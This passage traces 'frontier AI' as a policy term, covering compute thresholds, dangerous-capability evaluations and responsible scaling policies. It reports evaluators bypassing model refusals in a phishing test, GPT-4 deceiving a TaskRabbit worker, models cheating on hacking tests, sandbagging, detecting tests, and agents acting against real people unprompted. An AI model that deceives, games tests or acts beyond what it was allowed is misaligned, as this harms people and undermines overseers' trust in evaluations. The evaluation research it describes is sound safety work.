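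The replacement definition came largely from the companies. The Frontier Model Forum and the British government both wrote that frontier models can "perform a wide variety of tasks" and compared them with the "most advanced" models. UK government officials acknowledged that their definition built on ones from civil society and corporations. Stilgoe's complaint about industry influence therefore applies more to this definition than to the origin of the phrase.

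Britain's addition of "match or" fixed a fault in the companies' definition. The four companies that founded the forum had defined a frontier model as one that exceeds every existing model, which excluded all existing models, including their own.

It is less clear why officials dropped the danger clause, but the reason may have been diplomatic. With the clause gone, a government can invite China and Saudi Arabia to discuss the most advanced models without first asking them to agree that these models threaten global security.

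The same model can be frontier AI under one definition and not the other. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen would remain frontier AI under the white paper's definition even after ten better models came out, because it would be just as dangerous, but it would no longer qualify under the British definition. If the best models in the world turned out to be harmless, they would still qualify under the British definition, while the white paper's category might be empty.

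Officials didn't always keep the two meanings separate. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) says the government chose to define frontier AI as models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, but later lists better memory, planning and accuracy among the things future systems will need to "fully meet the definition of Frontier AI". The best models of October 2023 already met that definition, because it only required them to match the most advanced models of the time.

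The white paper had defined "frontier AI" partly by its danger. The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration wrote that particular safety risks arise at the frontier and that these could include "serious, even catastrophic, harm". This was a claim about frontier AI rather than part of its definition, so a reader could accept the category and reject the claim. The declaration also covered narrow AI that might cause harm, which the white paper had left out.

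Officials heard other views, but mostly late. The government held four official discussion events with bodies such as the Royal Society and the British Academy, all in October, after it had published the summit's scope. Infosecurity Magazine reported that critics wanted the summit to go beyond frontier AI. The government replied that existing international and domestic processes could better handle bias, misinformation and job losses. The declaration mentions fairness, bias and privacy, but the critics hardly changed the definition. This looks to some extent like agenda control, but by then the government was exercising it, with wording from the companies, and GovAI's own definition was among the things dropped.

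### Foundation models, general-purpose AI and frontier AI

The terms "frontier AI", "foundation model" and "general-purpose AI" overlap considerably, but "frontier AI" is the narrowest. "Foundation model" describes how a system is built and how people can use it, and the UK government took its version of the term from Stanford researchers. "General-purpose AI" describes the range of things a system can do and is also a legal category in the EU.

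For example, a small free model that translates and summarises text is a foundation model and may be general-purpose AI, but it isn't frontier AI. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was a great scientific advance, but the UK government excluded it from the October discussion paper because it does only one kind of task.

### From danger to a number

A company has to know whether a law applies to a model before training it, when nobody can yet measure what the model will be able to do. "Frontier AI Regulation" suggests two stand-ins for that measurement. Regulators could look for models that advance the state of the art, and could identify them by the very large amounts of computation used in training. A footnote suggests a figure of 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication), which was perhaps more than any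 developer had used by then.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations for reports to the government, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California legislators also used this threshold in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million, along with some modified versions.

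Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, in September 2025. According to the definitions reproduced by Counsel Stack, a "frontier model" is a foundation model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, with no cost test. The definition does not mention danger, which is covered by a separate term, "catastrophic risk", for the harms that developers have to plan for. The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines that term as a foreseeable risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, among other things. The laws therefore split the white paper's definition in two, using computation to determine which models are covered and danger to determine what their developers must consider.

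The EU's AI Act uses a similar test, but its legal category is "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" rather than "frontier AI". A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This is close to the wording Britain used in September 2023, three months before negotiators reached a deal on the Act. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A developer can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold to the category.

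| Law | Compute threshold | Extra test for large developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | None | Rules for these models have applied since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
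| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ | A separate tier with heavier duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

Only the EU and California thresholds are in force. The New York date comes from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). There is no federal threshold, because the executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models left the director of the National Security Agency to set the amount of computation, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

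California, New York and Illinois all use 10²⁶, but they did not choose it independently. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how New York amended its law to follow California's closely, and Crowell & Moring call California's law a model for the one in Illinois. The three states' agreement is therefore roughly as much support for the number as one state's choice would be. The match between the white paper's footnote and Biden's order is also weak evidence of influence. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so anyone who wanted a round number just above it would have picked 10²⁶.

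A great advantage of computation as a legal test is that a company can calculate it in advance. But it is a poor measure of danger, and it is getting worse, partly because more models will cross the threshold, including many that are far less capable than the best. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

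Developers also need less computation over time to reach a given level of performance. The UK government's October 2023 paper cited research suggesting that better algorithms halve the amount needed roughly every year. If that rate held for three years, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2026, which is only slightly above the EU threshold and far below California's.

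Distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one, creates a similar gap. New York's original act covered distilled models, but the final version leaves them out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Anderljung and colleagues anticipated such problems and wrote that the scope should eventually depend on more than computation. American legislators have so far kept the crude initial definition based on computation and added only a revenue test, which measures a company's size rather than what its model can do.

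### A worked example

There is a standard rule of thumb for estimating the computation in a training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make a prediction, and about four are used to work out how to adjust the parameter.

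Suppose an invented company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This is almost five times the EU threshold, so the EU will presume the model poses systemic risk if the company offers it in Europe. It is less than half of California's threshold, so the model doesn't count as "frontier" under California law.

The company then spends another 6 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model tries tasks and learns from its successes. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California counts this later training towards the total. The total is now 1.08 × 10²⁶, so California's law applies, and New York's and Illinois's will too from January. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms that Illinois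 also counts material modifications. If the company had planned the extra training from the start, California would have treated it as a frontier developer as soon as training began, because the state's definition includes computation that a developer intends to use. With revenue of $200 million, though, the company would avoid the heavier duties that California and New York impose on large developers.

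Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on its design, because many models use only some of their parameters on each token and the formula counts only those. If the model in the first training run had used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters on each token, training would have taken 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below every threshold in the table. The model would still count as general-purpose AI in Europe, where the Commission's guidelines use 10²³ operations as a rough marker for that wider category.

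### Objections to the word and to the category

Gina Helfrich of the University of Edinburgh wants people to stop using the term "frontier AI". In *The Harms of Terminology* (2024), Helfrich argued that it feeds hype about AI and helps people who worry about existential risk direct attention towards large future models. The word "frontier" also has a colonial history, because the American frontier was other people's land and the word made taking it sound like pioneering.

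The complaint about colonialism seems to me less damaging for policy, since the EU regulates much the same models under another name, apparently without losing anything. The complaint about attention is harder to answer. Anderljung and colleagues did write that frontier rules should be one part of a broader set of policies, and that governments should urgently address the risks of current systems. But officials used the category to set the scope of the Bletchley summit, as Helfrich describes, and that scope mostly excluded bias and job losses. Whether this did any harm depends on whether the other processes to which the government referred those problems made progress on them.

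Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, objected to regulating the category at all. His essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* appeared within days of the white paper. Howard argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe, just as nobody can guarantee that a computer or a pen is safe, because safety depends on how people use it. He therefore wanted governments to regulate uses. Licensing development, he argued, would give a few companies and states full access to the most powerful models and leave everyone else dependent on them. He thought this concentration of power could be more dangerous than the misuse that licensing was meant to prevent.

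The white paper replies to the first half of this objection. Rules about use work on hospitals and banks, which regulators can find and hold to account, but much less well on a terrorist with a downloaded model. Its reply to the second half is weaker. The GovAI summary by Anderljung and colleagues offers reassurance that the rules would affect only a handful of rich companies, but Howard feared a world in which only such companies can build these models. Anderljung and colleagues do, however, put regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator, first on their list of open questions.

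The three American states kept the frontier AI category that Howard disliked, but none has so far adopted the licences he feared most, which the white paper had suggested as one option. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the states' laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer in California can still train and release a model of any size without the state's permission.

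## Tests for dangerous capabilities

Legislators identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. But once a developer has at least partly trained a model, people can test it directly for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a hospital's network or helping an amateur make a pathogen. These tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, differ from benchmarks and red-teaming, the more familiar ways of testing a model.

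A dangerous-capability evaluation tests what a model could do without its safeguards, so the testers usually try to remove or bypass them first. Red-teaming is a search for flaws by people who think like attackers. A red team that spent a week trying to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for a bomb would learn mostly about the chatbot's safeguards. An ordinary benchmark is a set of short problems with a standard score, like a multiple-choice exam. It is useful for comparing models, but a high score in biology doesn't establish that a model could guide somebody through a laboratory procedure that keeps going wrong.

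What a model can do is also different from what it tends to do. A model that refuses every request for a phishing email may still be able to write a very good one. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "alignment evaluations" for tests of a model's tendencies, such as whether it resists being shut down. The paper treats a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it pursues the wrong goals. "Extreme" means something like tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

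### One evaluation, step by step

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at ARC Evals (now METR) describe an early evaluation in enough detail to follow from start to finish in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023).

The first step is a threat model, an account of how the harm would happen. Here an AI system earns money through freelance work or crime, uses it to rent computers, installs copies of itself on them, and changes its approach when something fails. ARC Evals called this "autonomous replication and adaptation". The system does not have to be able to escape from its developer, since somebody could steal or leak the weights. Once many copies were running outside human control, it would be very hard to say what they could do.

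A careless test of the whole scenario could let a model spread, so the researchers chose twelve smaller tasks, most of which a self-replicating system should be able to do. The easiest was to find a password in a set of files. One of the hardest was to steal a student's Harvard login with a phishing email. The student had agreed to this, and the researchers intercepted the emails.

The researchers then tried to draw out the models' best performance, a process called elicitation. A language model only produces text, so they wrote programs that ran its commands on a computer and returned the results to it. They built four agents by combining these programs with versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. When a model refused a task, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence such as "I will make a plan to accomplish this task", and the model usually continued. One run of the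 phishing task needed ten replacements.

The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made plausible plans but got stuck when something went wrong. In the phishing run, the agent researched a different person with the same name as the student.

This evaluation had no comparison with people who lacked the model, because the threat was a system acting alone. That comparison is essential when the threat is a person using a chatbot, since a would-be poisoner already has textbooks and search engines. Evaluators need to know how much the model adds, which is usually called "uplift".

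Suppose 100 biology students attempt a harmless laboratory task that stands in for a dangerous one. Half have an AI model and the internet, and half have only the internet. Ten of the 50 students with the model succeed (20%), compared with five of the 50 without it (10%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +24 percentage points, so the model may have given no help or a great deal. A much larger trial would show more clearly whether the model helps, but it would cost more, and the developer might replace the model before the trial finished.

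The last step is to infer risk from the results. Kinniment and colleagues reasoned that a system able to replicate in the wild would complete most of the twelve tasks. Their agents did not, so they concluded that those agents were far from being able to replicate. They limited this conclusion to the agents they had built, because the same models might do more with better tools or extra training. They also would not rule out that the next generation of models could replicate.

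### Why a failed task is weak evidence of safety

A model that completes a task can do it, at least under the test's conditions, but failure may mean only that the evaluators haven't found out how to get it to do the task. Shevlane and colleagues point out that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers discovered the benefit of step-by-step reasoning. Anyone who tested it in those months would have underestimated its abilities. Evaluators also often have only a few weeks before a release to find such techniques, while criminals have years.

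Evaluators usually cap the computation that an AI agent can use on a task. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising this cap also changes how capable a model appears, and even how fast the whole field appears to move.

Chance is a smaller problem, but one can at least calculate it. In 2024 OpenAI ran its own replication tests on a later model, and the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives a success rate of 0% across 100 trials. The trials covered several tasks, but treat them for simplicity as independent attempts at one. If the model's true success rate were 1%, the probability of seeing no successes would be

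0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A model that succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts would fail all 100 trials of a test more than a third of the time. Even with a success rate of 3%, it would fail them all about one time in twenty. A criminal who could run the model 1,000 times would expect ten successes at a rate of 1%, and might need only one. More trials would reduce this uncertainty, but they would not help if every trial used the same bad prompt.

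A failed test also goes out of date. METR now estimates how long a task would take a human programmer and finds the length at which models start to fail. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports that GPT-4 managed tasks of about four minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, managed tasks of about 12 hours. The replication results of 2023 are therefore no guide to current models. (Nor is human time a perfect measure of difficulty, since models struggle with some things that people do quickly.)

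One sensible response is to treat a model as dangerous until the tests are good enough to show otherwise. OpenAI did something like this before it released GPT-6 Astra in 2026. Its preliminary tests had not established that the model reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability, but the results were too strong for OpenAI to rule it out.

### Precedents outside the AI safety community

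Most of the methods used to test for dangerous capabilities are much older than the AI safety community. Armed forces used red teams during the Cold War, and by the early 1970s the US Air Force had people trying to break into its own computer systems.

In 1964 the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience and no access to secrets to design an atomic bomb. About three years later they had a credible design. The exercise measured what capable newcomers could do with published information alone. In a modern uplift trial, the group without the model serves the same purpose.

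Biologists had argued for years about research that might make pathogens more dangerous. In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before anyone carried them out. In 2022 chemists at a small American drug company reported that they had reversed the scoring in an AI program designed to avoid toxic molecules, and that in under six hours it had proposed 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. The chemists ran the experiment for a conference organised by a Swiss government laboratory that works on chemical and biological threats. It was in effect a dangerous-capability evaluation, and the founding network had no obvious influence on it.

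### The GPT-4 tests and the paper of May 2023

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began to recruit outside testers the same month. According to the company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), more than 50 experts took part, from fields including chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and education. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), through ARC Evals, separately tested whether GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself without help.

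ARC's preliminary finding was that GPT-4 was "ineffective" at replicating on its own. During its tests, ARC used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of replicating on its own, and called the risk speculative. However, ARC had not trained the model further on the tasks or tested the final version, and OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require both. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without waiting for this further work.

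Two months later, Shevlane and colleagues turned this kind of test into a general programme. They listed nine dangerous capabilities:

- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- acquiring weapons
- planning over long periods
- AI development
- situational awareness (for instance, recognising that a test is a test)
- self-proliferation

Developers were to test for these before, during and after training, report the results to outsiders, and let independent auditors check them.

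Thirteen of the paper's 21 authors worked at AI companies, ten of them at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. Two were at GovAI, Paul Christiano was at the Alignment Research Center, and the others came from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Collective Intelligence Project and universities including Cambridge, Toronto and Montréal, where Yoshua Bengio works. Markus Anderljung, Jade Leung and Divya Siddarth also helped write the frontier AI white paper that July. Many of the people who developed this idea already worked at the companies, so it is a little misleading to say that the AI safety community brought it to them from outside. Leung, then at OpenAI, had helped organise a workshop on dangerous-capability evaluations in February 2023, before GPT-4's public release.

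AI safety researchers' most distinctive addition to the older practices was to treat the AI system as a possible adversary, which might deceive its testers or spread without human help. Computer worms were a partial precedent, and OpenAI's report cites the Morris worm of 1988, but a worm cannot do freelance work or change its plans. The researchers also moved the tests earlier. Security testers normally examine a finished product, whereas Shevlane and colleagues wanted bad results to delay or pause a model's training. They also insisted on measuring abilities that a model's ordinary users would never see.

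Companies would probably have started testing whether chatbots could help with hacking and weapons even without the AI safety community, though perhaps a year or two later. Security and weapons experts already had the methods and an obvious reason to apply them to chatbots.

### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have people inside and outside their companies test new models for dangers including biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, bias, and the capacity of models to "self-replicate", or make copies of themselves.

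The last item, self-replication, is the most useful for tracing influence. Many people could have proposed tests for biological weapons, but hardly anyone outside the AI safety community was testing language models for self-replication in early 2023. Its inclusion on a White House list is therefore fairly strong evidence that the community's work had reached the drafters, though it doesn't show who suggested it to them. ARC had already run the test on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so those companies could have suggested it, and the promise added little to what they had already done.

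The commitments left out the demanding part of the proposal. They did not define what test result would be too dangerous or require anyone to pause training, and they applied only to future models more powerful than the best then available. This looks a lot like selective adoption, although seven competitors were never likely to agree voluntarily to much more.

### The British Taskforce and institute

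Britain built its own testing team. The first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the UK government published in September 2023, argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, or the companies would be "marking their own homework". But the government had almost nobody who could do the work. When the Taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June, the responsible department employed one researcher on frontier AI.

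So the Taskforce turned to outside organisations, and announced these partnerships:

| Partner | What it is | Planned work |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals | Nonprofit in the founding network | Assess risks just beyond current models before the Bletchley summit |
| Redwood Research | Nonprofit in the founding network | Contribute to the same work |
| RAND | Older defence think tank | Contribute to the same work |
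| Center for AI Safety | Nonprofit in the AI safety community | Connect the Taskforce with other scientists |
| Trail of Bits | Cybersecurity company | Study risks where hacking and frontier AI meet |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Nonprofit that develops ways of governing technology | Design tests of social effects |

Half of the partners came from the AI safety community. The Taskforce's researchers included people who had worked at Redwood and the Center for AI Safety, as well as at DeepMind and Microsoft, and Christiano sat on its advisory board. The board also included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, the deputy national security adviser and a leading family doctor. These officials did not need the AI safety community to tell them that hacking and biological weapons were dangerous. The community's influence was probably greatest on autonomous replication,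 where the progress report used ARC Evals' own phrase and no other partner had comparable experience.

The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Leung had become its chief technology officer by May 2024. The institute reports that it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, in areas including hacking, chemistry and biology. It also worked with its American counterpart to test models before release, beginning with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024.

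By then, testing for dangerous capabilities had spread well beyond the groups that started it. Irregular, a commercial security laboratory, worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

On 1 December 2026, the institute published its most striking results, from a simulated company network it had built called Zero Energy, which had strong defences and no deliberate way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target system in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. The models worked without human help, but the institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking,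 and nobody was defending the network. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, explains that a misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than the testers intended.

### Objections and replies

Critics of such tests can object that simulations differ from real networks. Zero Energy was small, with no cloud services or real users, and automated protection was its only active defence. This probably made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run bank. But Zero Energy also lacked the old, neglected equipment that attackers rely on in real networks, so the test could have either overstated or understated the models' ability to attack them. The institute's earlier simulations had planted weaknesses and weaker controls, and Zero Energy was partly a response to that criticism. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)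 describes the change since April, when a model first completed one of those easier networks, as a rapid advance. That comparison seems fair. Estimating how many real companies the models could break into would require different evidence, and the institute did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

Models can cheat on these tests. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. If a model finds the answer through a flaw in the test, its score overstates the skill being tested. AISI has released software for checking what an agent did during a run. Developers can also inflate scores by training a model on the test questions, either deliberately or by accident because the questions are online. Shevlane and colleagues compare deliberate cheating to the Volkswagen emissions scandal and suggest keeping some tests private, although outside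 scientists can't then examine them.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well because it recognises the test. When the institute put an open-source agent inside a closed test environment, the agent worked out which organisation was running it. A few months earlier, the institute had studied ten methods for detecting sandbagging. Until one of them is reliable, a low score from a very capable model is less trustworthy than the same score from GPT-4 was.

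The choice of experts and methods affects which dangers get tested. OpenAI acknowledged that its way of finding experts for GPT-4 favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. Shevlane and colleagues left out harms that depend mainly on how AI interacts with the economy and politics, because testing a model reveals little about them. That limit is reasonable for a test, but if governments then pay attention only to testable dangers, the people who choose the tests will control the policy agenda.

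The tests themselves can also cause harm. During one of the institute's hacking evaluations, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people without being asked to. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute reported the incident in August, paused its riskiest hacking tests, and resumed most of its work around the start of October with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Similar incidents had happened elsewhere. Shevlane and colleagues had warned in 2023 that evaluators would need safety rules of their own.

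Finally, people may trust the results too much. Shevlane and colleagues listed this among the dangers of their own proposal, and called evaluation necessary but not sufficient. They also cited ARC Evals' work as an example of an external audit. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, later wrote that it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic give it free access to their models. METR needs the developer's permission to test a model before release, but it can test a publicly available model without the developer's help, as it did with two from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

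## Capability thresholds and responsible scaling policies

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) is a public document in which an AI company decides in advance which model capabilities would be too dangerous and what it would do about them. "Scaling" means making AI systems more capable, whether through more computation or through better training and tools. Suppose a company finds in March that its new model can guide an amateur through most of the steps of making a pathogen, and it has already promised customers the model in April. Its managers will be under pressure to treat the result as less worrying than it is. They would probably choose better if they had decided how to respond a year earlier, when no launch was at stake.

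### Thresholds and if-then commitments

A capability threshold is a specified level of model ability. A company might set one at the point where a model can help someone with a biology degree make a dangerous virus. A risk threshold is the largest chance of a given harm that a company or society will accept. An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model reaches a capability threshold, named safeguards will be in place or work will stop.

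Some invented numbers show how the two kinds of threshold can come apart. Say that 50 people a year seriously try to start an epidemic, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI. That makes 0.005 expected successes a year, or one every 200 years. A model that raises each person's chance to 5 in 10,000 would make it one every 40 years. If safeguards prevent 95% of these people from getting any help, the figure is

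0.005 + (0.05 × 0.02) = 0.006 successes a year

or about one every 167 years. A government that tolerated an increase of up to 0.002 a year would allow the model with its safeguards and forbid it without them. The model's capabilities are the same in both cases.

Nobody knows how many people would try to misuse a model, so companies mostly use capability thresholds, because they can at least test what a model can do. Every threshold still depends on a guess about attackers and safeguards, but companies rarely write that guess down.

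### METR's proposal

METR, then called ARC Evals, posted the main early account of the idea, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, on 26 September 2023. The post lists five parts of a good RSP and illustrates them with the example of a model that might help people make biological weapons.

- Limits are the observations that would make further scaling unsafe. In the example, the model can walk would-be terrorists through biology protocols that used to require an expert.
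- Protections are the measures that would contain the danger. The developer must make sure that users, including its own staff, cannot get the model to help with weapons. It also needs security good enough to stop anyone from stealing the weights and removing those restrictions.
- Evaluation means tests that catch early warning signs promptly.
- Response is what happens if the model passes a limit before the protections are ready. If the developer can't prevent misuse, it doesn't deploy the model, even internally. If it can't prevent theft, it secures the weights as well as it can and avoids developing more models with that ability.
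- Accountability means that outsiders can check whether the developer keeps its word, and that the developer doesn't change the policy in a rush or in secret.

For some abilities, such as automating AI research, METR thought adequate protections might require basic scientific advances. In that case, an RSP might commit the developer to pausing indefinitely.

METR expected the idea to appeal to people who disagreed about the danger. People who think catastrophe is close should expect the tests to find dangerous abilities soon and development to stop, while those who think the worry is premature should expect the tests to find nothing and development to continue, so both can support the same policy. This works only if the tests are accurate enough to show who was right. METR stated this condition in brackets, and it later caused most of the problems.

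METR also saw that careful companies might stop while careless ones carried on, so it suggested an escape clause. A developer could keep scaling if it believed other developers' work posed an unacceptable risk and had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

### Older models for the idea

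Biologists have used a similar system for decades. American health agencies published four biosafety levels in 1984. A laboratory that handles harmless bacteria needs little more than a sink and basic safe practices, while one that handles Ebola needs sealed suits and its own air supply. Medical researchers also often set a stopping rule before a drug trial begins, so that nobody has to decide during the trial how many deaths should end it.

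In laboratory biosafety and large clinical trials, people other than those who want to do the work usually have some say. Regulators and funders hold laboratories to the biosafety rules, and a separate committee typically watches a large trial's results. Under an RSP, the company itself writes the rule, runs most of the tests and judges the results.

AI companies had made conditional promises before. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if that rival came close to building artificial general intelligence first.

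### September 2023

METR credited Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content and design of RSPs, and thanked Holden Karnofsky and METR's Chris Painter for help with framing and language. Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, had worked with METR that year to develop and pitch the idea.

Anthropic (2023) published the first responsible scaling policy on 19 September, a week before METR's public explanation of the idea. In it, the company describes its commitments as "in the spirit of" the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanks ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". The policy also mentions emerging government proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States.

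Anthropic, a California state senator and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, were among those who had taken up the phrase "responsible scaling" before its designers at METR published their account of it. METR wrote that it had been consulting several parties about the idea, and its first footnote cites a press release from the senator and a speech by Donelan, both of which discussed it.

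These acknowledgements are much better evidence of the founding network's influence than a matching phrase would be, but they show only where the idea came from. Anthropic's founders belonged to the same circles as METR's, so Anthropic's adoption of the policy is weak evidence that RSPs could persuade an outsider.

### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic modelled its "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs, loosely on biosafety levels. ASL-1 covers systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covers systems that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to be much use to a terrorist. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. It had already promised the White House in July that it would take many of the measures required at that level.

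The new obligations began at ASL-3. A model would reach that level if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse beyond what search engines and textbooks already allow. It would also reach ASL-3 if it succeeded at 50% of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. Anthropic had developed these tasks in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals. The company had to have security that non-state attackers were unlikely to defeat before training such a model further, and had to put the model through intensive testing by experts before releasing it.

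Anthropic did not define ASL-4 in the policy, but committed to doing so before it first trained an ASL-3 model. It compared this approach to "building the airplane while flying it". Biosafety officials can write rules for Ebola because the virus already exists, but no models at the higher ASLs had been built yet.

The policy committed Anthropic to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could scale faster than it could follow the safety procedures. A footnote excluded other companies' language models from the baseline for measuring risk, so a competitor's release of a dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to release one too.

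### Did RSPs displace a pause?

Some supporters of the moratorium proposed in the March 2023 open letter were unhappy with RSPs. They feared that companies would use the policies to look responsible while they kept scaling, and that legislators would accept a promise to stop later instead of passing a law to make companies stop now. Some critics also disliked the name, since "responsible scaling" implies that scaling will continue.

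METR edited its text on 26 October 2023 in response to such worries. The revised version says that voluntary commitments won't be enough to contain the risks and that RSPs are no substitute for regulation. A footnote explains that METR did not want readers to think conditional pauses were a good substitute for an immediate pause, if the world could achieve one globally and reliably. It adds that staff views on this varied.

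This answers the charge that METR opposed a pause, but not the charge that RSPs made one less likely. The evidence on the second charge is thin. The open letter had already failed, so the campaign for a pause had little momentum left. Yet the newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls that many people who feared extinction understood RSPs as a compromise in which they accepted continued development in exchange for a trigger that would stop it. If that is right, RSPs reduced the pressure for a pause among the people most likely to demand one.

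### How the policies spread

Britain took up the idea within weeks. Just before the Bletchley summit, the government published guidance on nine safety processes for frontier AI companies, listing "responsible capability scaling" first. Companies were to set risk thresholds in advance, say what they would do at each one, and be prepared to pause if their safeguards were not ready. The guidance was voluntary, but it kept more of METR's design than one might expect, given that the government was also trying to attract AI companies.

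OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) claims some credit for both and says they followed "within a few months" of its own policy. OpenAI's came three months later and Google DeepMind's eight. Anthropic's example may well have mattered, but the dates don't show how much, because the British government had also been asking companies for their policies, and people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had helped write the 2023 paper on dangerous-capability evaluations.

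If-then commitments reached their high point, at least on paper, at the Seoul summit in May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung, the Emirati company G42 and China's Zhipu AI, most of which had no roots in the AI safety community. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025, with thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

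Companies were slower to comply. METR's list from February 2025, the month of the deadline, had eight companies, half the number that had signed in Seoul. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI's Williams and Freund counted 11 companies besides Anthropic that had frameworks by March 2026. They add that many of these companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so the twelve are not independent.

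### Three frameworks compared

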